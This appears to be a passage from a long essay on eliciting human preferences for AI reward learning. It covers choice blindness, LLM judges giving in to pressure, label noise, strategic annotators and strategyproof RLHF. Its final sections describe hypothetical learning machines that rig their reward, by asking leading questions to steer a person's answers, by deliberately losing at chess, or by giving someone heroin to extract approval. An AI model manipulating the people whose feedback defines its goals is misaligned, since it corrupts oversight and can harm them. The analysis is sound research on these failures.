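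The researchers call this choice blindness. People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some explanations fit only the swapped photograph, such as praise for a woman's dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde. Others fit only the original, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were afraid to say so. In a later study, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen.

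The experiment shows that people can accept, and fluently defend, an answer that is the opposite of the one they gave. Someone who misses a swap may still have had a preference. They may have liked one face better, forgotten which, and made up a reason when the experimenter asked for one. Showing them the same pair again would test the preference itself.

People might be harder to fool about moral questions than about two strangers' faces, because they have spent longer thinking about morality. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested this in 2012 with what they called a self-transforming survey. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between 33 and 50 per cent of the changes at once, and that some defended the reverse of the position they had taken. The detection rate was much higher than the 13 per cent for faces, but people still missed at least half of the changes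 at first.

### Annotators shown the reply they had rejected

Wu then tried the method on the kind of comparison that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 conversations and chose the better of two replies. After ten of these choices, Wu showed them a page with a single reply, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. In four of these ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected. The page had no label such as "A" or "B", and people could not look back at the two replies side by side.

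The 50 people failed to object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, with a 95 per cent interval of 86.2 to 94.2 per cent. Thirty-nine of them objected to none of their four swaps, so the 18 objections came from 11 people. The interval was calculated as if the swaps were independent, but each person contributed four, so the true uncertainty is larger. The justifications are more informative than the overall rate.

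| What people wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the reply they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped reply | 21.0% |
| Something vague, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page instead showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Only a fifth of the justifications defended the reply on the screen in this way. In over a third, people defended the reply they had chosen, even though the page showed a different one. They seem to have remembered their reasons and paid little attention to the page. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Some of them may have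 assumed the website had a fault and carried on.

Language models sorted the justifications into these groups, with some checking by hand, so the shares are approximate. But they suggest that the 91 per cent includes many people who still had their original preference.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to compare replies, so Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs. Each model chose a reply and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly thanked it for preferring the other reply. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent.

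Unlike the human participants, the models still had their earlier answers in the conversation. When Wu had them first give a label without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models continued to reject the statement almost every time.

The models did far worse under pressure, in another test where the message named their choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which the test ran properly, the median model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time. A model that can look up its earlier answer will therefore not necessarily keep to it. Most of the models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or are now dated, so current judges may do better.

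### Reversed labels and smaller rewards

Wu's third experiment measured how wrong answers in the training data affect a reward function. Wu took 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot replies, reversed a share of them at random, and used them to train reward models (programs that score replies). The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher, on average, a model scored the reply people preferred than the other reply. The margin halved when 16.3 per cent of the comparisons were reversed for the model with 86 million parameters and 32.6 per cent for the model with 2 billion.

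Reversing 10 per cent of labels reduced the share of test pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 per cent reduced it by 4.5 points. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check does not detect the damage.

The noisily rational model, however, predicts a smaller margin when answers become less reliable. Suppose 95 out of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B. At β = 1, this implies that A's reward is higher by 2.94. If someone reverses 16.3 per cent of the labels, about 80 out of 100 will favour A, and the inferred difference falls by roughly half, to 1.41. A is still better, and halving every difference in reward would not change which reply is best.

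Rankings are therefore a better measure of the harm, and they got worse. With 30 per cent of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its ranking of about 20 per cent of test pairs. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. The benefit shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information. The corrupted models' scores kept rising, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen an improvement.

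The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Wu suggests that people are also most likely to miss a swap in close pairs, but the evidence for this comes from the language models, not the 50 people.

### From missed swaps to false confirmations

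Wu swapped the replies after people had chosen, whereas in ordinary annotation the software records the choice and nobody changes it. The 91 per cent is therefore not an error rate for training labels, and these experiments, even taken together, do not show that most labels are false. Estimating that rate would require showing people the same pairs again and counting how often they chose differently, which Wu leaves for future work. The participants were also judging unfamiliar texts in which they had no stake, and nobody asked them about a reward function.

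The result is more relevant to values cards and candidate reward functions, because the person's acceptance is the evidence that they are right. In the earlier example, a values card had an even chance of being right. If people confirmed 91 per cent of wrong cards, a yes would raise that chance only to 0.51. If they confirmed 50 to 67 per cent of them, as with the moral attitudes, a yes would raise it to between 0.59 and 0.66.

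People confirming a reward function might notice errors more or less often than Wu's participants did. Wu never asked, "Is this the reply you chose?", and a direct question might make people check. But Wu's participants had read both replies moments before, while someone confirming a reward function may have to compare a machine's summary with a long interview, or with values they have never put into words. Accepting a false statement may also change what people want. Wu cites studies in which swapped faces influenced later choices and reversed political answers changed how people intended to vote.

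A direct test could adapt the experiment with reversed values cards to measure recognition and repetition in the same people. A few hundred dispatchers would each decide where to send 30 loads of food, and a program would describe the reward function that fits each dispatcher's decisions, along with some deliveries it would lead to. One group would see their own reward functions, and another would see theirs with the weights on need and food saved swapped. Both groups would answer "Is this how you decide?" A third group would see nothing. A week later, everyone would decide about the same 30 loads again.

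The first two groups would supply the two rates needed to interpret a yes. The people who saw exchanged weights would fall into four categories:

| | Makes the same decisions again | Decides differently |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the false description | Has a stable preference and recognises it | Recognises the earlier decisions but no longer agrees with them |
| Accepts the false description | Has a stable preference, but a yes is poor evidence of it | Had no settled preference, or the description changed it |

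The third group would help explain the bottom right-hand category. If its members changed their decisions as often as the others did, the preferences were probably unsettled from the start. If they changed them less often, and the others had moved towards the false description, the description probably had an effect.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should find out whether answers express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

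- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference forms while the person is answering and depends on which considerations come to mind.
- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a rater who has not read the reply.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, even if they have not fully settled.

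The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on political opinion. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same survey questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. More data cannot help a learner infer a preference that does not exist, but the learner will still fit a reward function to the answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to tell the kinds apart. Researchers can ask the same question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. For example, low agreement over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference.

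They accept that many judgements probably rest on stable preferences, particularly where one reply is clearly better. They also think a constructed preference can be worth learning from. Someone who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a reward function can represent that.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing sets of ratings. In one of them, PRISM, they found 44 cases where a person's ratings of the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

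The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general. The classification also depended on their own view of whether anybody could have a preference about the content. The greeting ratings also have a simpler explanation. The person may have been satisfied with the greeting every time but not known what number to give it. If asked to compare it with a rude greeting, they might have given the same answer all three times.

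In the other set, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers considered three pairs of requests to have the same meaning in different words. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

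Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference. But the rater may have had a firm view about sabotaging reactors and not realised that the second request was dangerous, since maximising power sounds like ordinary engineering. Explaining the request would then fix the problem, whereas discarding the rating would lose a real preference.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points. In their detailed analysis, however, the 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

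The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with the verdicts of panels drawn from everyone, those of panels containing only the more consistent raters flipped on 17 prompts, and those of panels containing only the less consistent raters flipped on 11. It is not clear how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent. Some verdicts would flip after any change of panel, because people were almost evenly divided on those prompts. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many flips happen for this reason.

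For this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency by how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of prompts rated by the same person. They did not compare repeated answers. Suppose one rater scores five privacy requests 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, and another scores all five 70. The first would tend to count as less consistent, even if she would give exactly the same scores next month. She may be distinguishing a question about where a chief executive went to college from an attempt to get a child's school records.

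The less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency. Given how consistency was measured, the pattern could also mean that people who consider each request separately find more requests harmless. If so, removing these raters would make the reward function stricter and less able to distinguish between requests. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

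### What repetition can and cannot show

Repeating questions is a more direct and fairly cheap check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but too few to measure consistency precisely. If a person would agree with herself 80 per cent of the time in the long run, her agreement over 20 repeats could easily be from about 62 to 98 per cent.

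We can also use the results to estimate how reliably people choose. If someone picks the better option with probability q, independently each time, they will give the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². The 79 per cent agreement in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* would imply q = 0.88 if all the pairs of values were equally difficult, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2 at β = 1. People who remember their earlier answers will agree with themselves more often, which makes this estimate of q too high.

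However, repeating a question does not expose an error that recurs. If the wording leads a dispatcher to choose the worse charity 73 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, she will give the same answer twice 61 per cent of the time, and so will someone who chooses that charity equally often because she prefers it. Researchers could tell the two apart only by changing the wording.

Rewording a question will not help if people understand every version in the same unintended way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three raters who judge whether replies are "helpful". One takes this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third practical. Each can have a genuine preference and pass every consistency check. A learner that combines their answers would treat a disagreement about a word as a disagreement about values. The researchers recommend detecting this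 by interviewing raters about how they interpret the question, or by using statistical tests for items that work differently in different groups.

Consistency checks could miss the confusion between immediate reward and long-term value for the same reason. A dispatcher who always counts tomorrow's deliveries when a learner asks about today's will give the same answer next week, and probably to a paraphrase as well. A better check is a follow-up question whose answer depends on the interpretation. If she says a delivery is worth at least 6, the learner could ask whether it would still be worth at least 6 if the van were out of service tomorrow. If she says no, her first answer included tomorrow's deliveries.

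## When people know their answers will train a machine

A dispatcher may understand a question, know what she wants, and still answer falsely because she knows what the software will do with her answer. If she thinks it sends too little food to distant pantries, she can claim to care about need far more than she does. She would pass a consistency check because she would exaggerate in the same direction every time.

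Careless answers, unlike strategic ones, can come from having no stake in the result. Someone paid by the hour to compare replies from a chatbot she will never use loses nothing by clicking at random. In the noisily rational model, a careless person has a low β, and a learner that estimates β can allow for that. A strategic person may choose very reliably, but according to a reward function that isn't hers. People answer more carefully when their answers decide what a machine does, but they also have more reason to steer it.

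In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to write racist and sexist posts, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) cite this case in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* and use a controlled experiment to test whether people also change their behaviour when they know it will train an AI.

### A bargaining game that trains a machine

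The researchers used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total.

In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online played 24 rounds as the responder, half with human proposers and half with an AI. Offers ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session, and reminded them with a picture of a webcam in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Everyone earned $8.50 an hour, plus 5 per cent of their winnings from one round drawn at random. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or about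 0.6 cents on average.

The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01). For higher offers, the groups did not differ significantly. The people training an AI might have hoped to profit later, since they expected to face that AI themselves and their bonus would rise to 15 per cent. The second experiment therefore included people whose AI would play only with others. It had 127 people training an AI for themselves, 107 training one for others, and 101 controls. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the controls did (p < 0.001), and their rejection rates were about the same.

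This suggests that people will pay to influence a machine even when they don't expect to benefit. But the amounts were tiny, and Treiman and colleagues note that people may have hoped others would return the favour. Also, only the training groups saw the webcam, so some people may have punished unfairness more because they felt watched. Showing the same picture to a control group would reveal how much of the effect came from feeling watched.

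*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from WashU, the researchers' university. Some participants played again after hearing that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not, which the researchers interpret as a habit. Kool told WashU that the researchers had not asked people about their motives, and that people might not have been thinking about future consequences.

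*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments on how much people calculate when training AI. Participants trained an AI responder, which would answer proposals that they or other people made in a follow-up session. Someone training it for their own later use could earn the most by accepting every offer, because they would take the money now and later face an AI that accepted very low offers. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation, although someone who deliberately set out to train an AI to refuse unfair deals might have made the same choices.

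Knowing that a machine will learn from their choices does not always make people fairer. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, had one person in each pair choose 30 times between two ways of dividing points, with 100 points worth one euro. An algorithm trained on those choices then made another division, which affected both people's pay. The choosers did not behave differently when told that the algorithm would also decide for a future pair, or when they also received a payment that depended on that pair's earnings. They became fairer when there was also a 50 per cent chance of swapping that payment with their partner's. All the choosers, including the comparison group, knew that they were training an algorithm, so the study measured the effect of adding consequences, whereas Treiman and colleagues measured the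 effect of mentioning training at all.

### Distortion or a better answer

Whether the extra rejections mislead a learner depends on what the machine is for. Suppose that in ordinary play people accept 80 per cent of $3 offers and all $5 offers. An AI proposer designed to keep as much money as possible offers $3, because keeping $7 in 80 per cent of cases earns it $5.60 on average, while offering $5 earns it only $5. But if the people training it accept only 60 per cent of $3 offers, that offer earns it $4.20 on average, so it makes the fair $5 offer the trainers wanted.

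If a developer used the same data to train a program that accepts or rejects offers on a person's behalf, the program would turn down $3 more often than the person would have in ordinary play. Although the choices were good evidence of how people wanted a proposer to treat them, they would be a poor guide to which offers those people would take.

In the 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess. A wrong guess can change a person's answers even if their values stay the same. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports a similar effect in selection decisions, such as those about job candidates. People presented themselves as more analytical when an AI was assessing them because they believed that AI particularly values analytical characteristics.

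*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who compare a chatbot's replies. They may apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, provide evidence, or exercise their own authority over what the system does. The extra rejections are distortions if the developer wants evidence about how people bargain, but they are a reasonable use of authority if people are entitled to decide how a machine should treat them. Someone can likewise vote for a tax that she would not pay voluntarily, without contradicting herself.

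The distinction is harder to apply because the effect lasts. A developer who wanted people's ordinary choices might ask them again and promise not to use the answers for training. But in the 2024 experiments, people who had already trained an AI kept playing differently from those who had not. They may have formed a habit or come to care more about fairness.

### Exaggerating to move an average

The players in these games mostly pushed in the same direction, towards fairness. But when people disagree about what a machine should do, each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two dispatchers rate from 0 to 10 how much priority the software should give to distant pantries, and the system uses the mean. One wants 6, and the other reports 2. If the first reports 6, the mean is 4, but if she reports 10, the mean is 6, which is what she wants.

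The second dispatcher, who really wants 2, may anticipate this and report 0. The mean is then 5, and neither dispatcher can move it any closer to the rating they want. Honest ratings would have given a mean of 4. The exaggerated ratings also make the dispatchers seem to disagree by 10 points when they really disagree by 4.

People can exaggerate in comparisons too, by always choosing the option they prefer. Suppose two people each compare A and B many times. The first prefers A by a reward of 1, and the second prefers B by 1.5. At β = 1, the first will choose A 73 per cent of the time and the second 18 per cent. A learner that pools their answers will infer that B is better, because A wins only 46 per cent of comparisons. This is correct if the aim is to maximise their total reward. But if the first person chooses A every time, A will win 59 per cent of comparisons and the learner will infer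 that A is better.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback when the learner does not keep track of who gave each answer. The theorem assumes that everyone answers according to the noisily rational model, that each person's share of the answers is the same for every question, and that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. A person then gains by answering as if all her rewards were larger than they are, and exaggerating a little more always helps, so there is no best amount. The learner can't detect this from her choices alone, because they look just like the choices of someone who checks every answer carefully.

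People can also gain by lying about which of two options is better. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a learner that pools comparisons without knowing why people's answers differ is implicitly using a Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Suppose three people rank A first, B second and C third, while two others rank B first, A second and C third. A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two others pretend to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 and B wins. The paper treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. Many paid annotators probably don't understand this, but members of a food charity who helped to design its algorithm might.

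### The median and its cost

Using the median (the middle report when all are put in order) instead of the mean removes this motive on a single scale. If three dispatchers want 2, 5 and 6, the median is 5. If the one who wants 6 reports 10, the median stays at 5, and if she reports less than 5, it moves further from what she wants. Similarly, the one who wants 2 can't lower the median and can only raise it by reporting more than 5. The one who wants 5 already has what he wants.

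The argument works for any odd number of people if each has one preferred level and likes other levels less the farther they are from it on either side. With only two people there is no middle report, and averaging the two gives them a reason to exaggerate again. The condition on preferences can also fail. A dispatcher might want distant pantries to get full priority but think that partial priority wastes fuel, so if she can't have 10, she wants the number as low as possible. If the others report 4 and 8, her honest report of 10 makes the median 8, but reporting 0 makes it 4, which she prefers.

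The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose a charity packs one kind of snack box for three pantries and asks each how many points a box should lose for containing nuts. Two say 0, and the third, which feeds children with allergies, truthfully says 9. A box with nuts would lose 3 points if the charity used the mean, but none if it used the median.

### What guaranteed honesty costs

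Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study training one machine on several people's comparisons. They call a training method strategyproof if nobody can do better under their own reward function by answering as though they had a different one. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that everyone answers according to the noisily rational model. The aim is to maximise the average of their rewards.

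One of their proofs uses an example like this. One dispatcher values only need, another values only food saved, and the machine has to choose between two deliveries.

| | Delivery A | Delivery B |
|---|---|---|
| Need (first dispatcher's reward) | 2 | 3 |
| Food saved (second dispatcher's reward) | 2 | 0 |
| True total | 4 | 3 |
| Total if the first dispatcher pretends to dislike saving food | 2 | 3 |

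If both dispatchers are honest, the machine chooses A and the first dispatcher gets 2. If she answers as though she lost a point for every point of food saved, A appears to be worth 0 to her and 2 in total. The machine then chooses B, she gets 3, and the true total falls from 4 to 3.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic person can bring the average reward close to zero under an existing method that tries to maximise it. The person does this by claiming to care greatly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

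But making a method strategyproof can also lower the average reward. Their main theorem implies that, without further assumptions, the average reward under any strategyproof method can be as low as 1/k of the best possible, where k is the number of people. With ten people, the machine may achieve only a tenth of the best possible average reward, however many answers it collects.

The proof treats the machine's possible behaviours as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two candidates. Following one voter goes badly when everyone else wants the opposite, and choosing between two candidates goes badly when both are nearly worthless to everybody. These are worst cases. Following one voter does no harm when everyone agrees, but then nobody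 has a reason to lie either.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by adding assumptions and accepting a method that is only approximately strategyproof. Their method has four steps.

1. It estimates each person's weights separately from that person's answers.
2. It works out which other weights are also plausible, given how few answers there are.
3. It takes the median across people for each feature, for every plausible combination of weights.
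4. It chooses the policy whose lowest score under any of those medians is highest.

The most that a person can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. How far the machine can fall short of the best average reward depends on two terms, √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of people. Doubling the number of people reduces the first term by 29 per cent but doubles the second, unless each person answers four times as many questions. The questions must also cover everything the machine might do, not only its best behaviour, because false answers could push it towards any policy.

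The extra assumption is that the machine can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. This fails in the table above, where the machine can achieve 3 for need or 2 for food saved but not both. Most hard decisions in food rescue involve such trade-offs. The result also relies on the median being close to the mean when there are many people. If a third of pantries would subtract 9 points for nuts and the rest none, the median would be 0 and the mean 3 however many pantries took part.

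Kleine Buening and colleagues describe another method, proposed by Hao and Duan, that gives more influence over time to the people whose answers prove most accurate. This rewards honesty when some people are better informed than others. It is harder to apply when people want different things from the machine, since there may be no correct answer to judge them by.

### Paying for a truthful answer

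Experimental economists often use payments to make honesty worthwhile. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, a person who owns an item writes down the lowest price they would accept for it, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the written one, the person sells at the drawn price. Otherwise, they keep the item.

Suppose the item is worth $2 to its owner. If she writes $3 and the experimenter draws $2.50, she keeps the item and misses a profitable sale. If she writes $1 and the experimenter draws $1.50, she has to sell at a loss. She can avoid both mistakes by writing $2, since her answer determines whether she sells but not the price she gets.

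Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested the method with a card that people could exchange for $2, so its value was known in advance. The method did not recover that value. They argue that some people misunderstood the rules and thought they would receive the price they wrote, as in an ordinary sale, where asking for more than $2 makes sense. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result. Larger payments may not fix this, because people who have misunderstood the rules will only try harder to do well under the rules they have in mind.

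People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) identified which participants understood the pricing method and concluded that confusion about the rules did not cause the effect. A learner could therefore get different values from the same person depending on whether it asked for a selling price or a buying price, even if she understood both questions.

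The method is also hard to use for valuing a machine's future conduct, because the experimenter must be able to hand over the item or take it away, and a person can't own a delivery policy that affects a whole city. Suppose a dispatcher says she would need at least $40 to let the software skip a pantry that has had nothing for six weeks. If the experimenter draws $50, the software must actually skip the pantry for the offer to be real, so she gets the money and other people go hungry. Many dispatchers would refuse to name a price, and the prices others gave might reflect how much they needed the money.

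The payment also has to outweigh the influence she would gain by lying. Giving a false price may cost her more than she gains if it affects only one delivery. But if her answer trains software that will make thousands of deliveries, she may gladly lose a few dollars to push the software in the direction she wants, just as the players in the ultimatum game gave up small sums.

Other payments don't require anyone to buy or sell the machine's behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment methods that encourage truthful answers when nobody can check them against the facts. One of these, the Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. If people expect 25 per cent of dispatchers to put need first and 40 per cent do, those who put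 need first earn a bonus. The bonus gives a bored annotator a reason to think, but a dispatcher who cares more about where the food goes than about the money still has a reason to exaggerate.

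## When the machine gains from a particular answer

People exaggerate because their answers affect what the machine does. Their answers can also affect the machine's score. Suppose delivery software asks a dispatcher whether nearby or distant pantries should come first, then earns points for following her answer. Nearby runs are quick, so it can earn 10 points a day if she chooses nearby pantries and only 4 if she chooses distant ones. When asked a neutral question, such as "Which pantries should come first?", she chooses nearby pantries half the time. When asked a leading question, such as "To save fuel, shall we put the nearby pantries first?", she chooses them 90 per cent of the time.

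- Neutral question: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points on average
- Leading question: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points on average

Software that maximises its points will ask the leading question, even though it learns nothing more about her that way. It will do this even if nobody programmed it to manipulate people, as long as it learns its reward from her answers and chooses its questions by how many points it expects from them.

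Mindermann and colleagues' learner has no incentive to favor a particular answer, because it chooses questions based on the expected information from their answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines machines that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

### When the answer is only evidence

Now suppose the dispatcher already has a reward function, equally likely to favour A or B, and the software's score depends on that function whatever she says. She answers the neutral question truthfully. She answers A to the leading question whenever she wants A, and 80 per cent of the time when she wants B, so she answers A to it 90 per cent of the time overall, as before. The software has all this information. Putting nearby pantries first scores 10 if she wants A and 0 if she wants B. Putting distant ones first scores 4 if she wants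 B and 0 if she wants A.

| Question | Answer | Chance of this answer | Probability that she wants A | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Neutral | B | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Leading | A | 0.9 | 0.56 | 5.56 |
| Leading | B | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |

The neutral question is still worth 7 points on average, but the leading question is now worth only 5.4. Without asking anything, the software could put nearby pantries first and average 5 points. After the leading question, the probability that she wants A averages 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, the same as before the question. The wording of a question can't change that average, so the software gains only from questions whose answers give it information about what she wants.

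### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues define these differences precisely. They call the complete record of a machine's actions and observations a history, h. A learning process, ρ, gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) at the end of that history. Weighting the reward functions by these probabilities gives the average reward function the machine has learned:

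e(h) = sum over R of P(R | h, ρ) × R

Before acting, the machine has a prior, ξ, which gives a probability to each environment μ it might be in. An environment here includes how people would answer each question. Under policy π, the machine can expect to learn:

E(π) = sum over h of P(h | π, ξ) × e(h)

- A process is **unriggable** if E(π) is the same for every policy, and stays so from any point the machine might reach.
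- It is **riggable** if the machine can change this average by choosing a different policy.
- It is **uninfluenceable** if the environment settles which reward function is correct, or how likely each one is, and the machine only gathers evidence about the environment. Formally, some rule η must exist such that P(R | h, ρ) = sum over μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

In the opening example, the neutral question gives an average of 0.5 R_A + 0.5 R_B and the leading question gives 0.9 R_A + 0.1 R_B, so the process is riggable. When the dispatcher's reward function is a fixed fact, the process is uninfluenceable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the machine cannot expect evidence about a fact to favour one side before seeing it.

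An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. Banking would give the child a reward of 10, and medicine a reward of 1.

| What the child believes about the parents | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
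| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Either parent says banker half the time, but if they disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child can choose a career by choosing a parent |

A machine can seriously manipulate even an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a machine plays White or Black at chess, and the machine normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the machine gets its reward when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

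Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. But the counterpart can treat reward functions as correct that nobody would give a child as advice. For example, when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the correct reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's if both parents would say banker, and an equal mixture of the two if they would disagree. When the mother says banker, these two cases are equally likely and average out to the banker's reward function, as they should. The chess machine's uninfluenceable counterpart would still choose to lose, so a process can meet the definition of uninfluenceable without learning anything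 about what people want.

### Worse under every candidate

A riggable process can lead a machine to choose an action that is certain to be worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and loses one point for asking the mother.

| Reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
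| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher in both rows. But the child asks the mother, because that makes the banker's reward function the correct one, for a score of 9, while asking the father makes the doctor's correct, for a score of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a machine with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for every riggable process, the machine would make such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the reward functions. A relabelling replaces each function with another in a way that preserves mixtures between them. A riggable process that causes no trouble with one set of rewards could therefore cause trouble with another.

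Armstrong's forum post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes a machine that can check which of two equally likely reward functions is correct and then pursue it, scoring 1 on the correct function and −2 on the other. The machine's expected score on each function is −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by doing nothing. Checking is still the right choice because the machine loses points only on the function that turns out to be wrong.

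The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a more human example in a comment on the post. A machine is deciding whether to give someone heroin or ask them first. Its designers have ensured that it always gets more reward for asking than for acting without permission. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that they approve. If it asks, they say no.

| What the machine learns | Reward for giving the drug | Reward for asking |
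|---|---|---|
| The person approves, because it gave the drug | 5 | 7 |
| The person disapproves, because it asked | −1 | 1 |

Asking is better by 2 in both rows, but the machine can't compare actions within a row. It scores 5 if it gives the drug and 1 if it asks, so it gives the drug.

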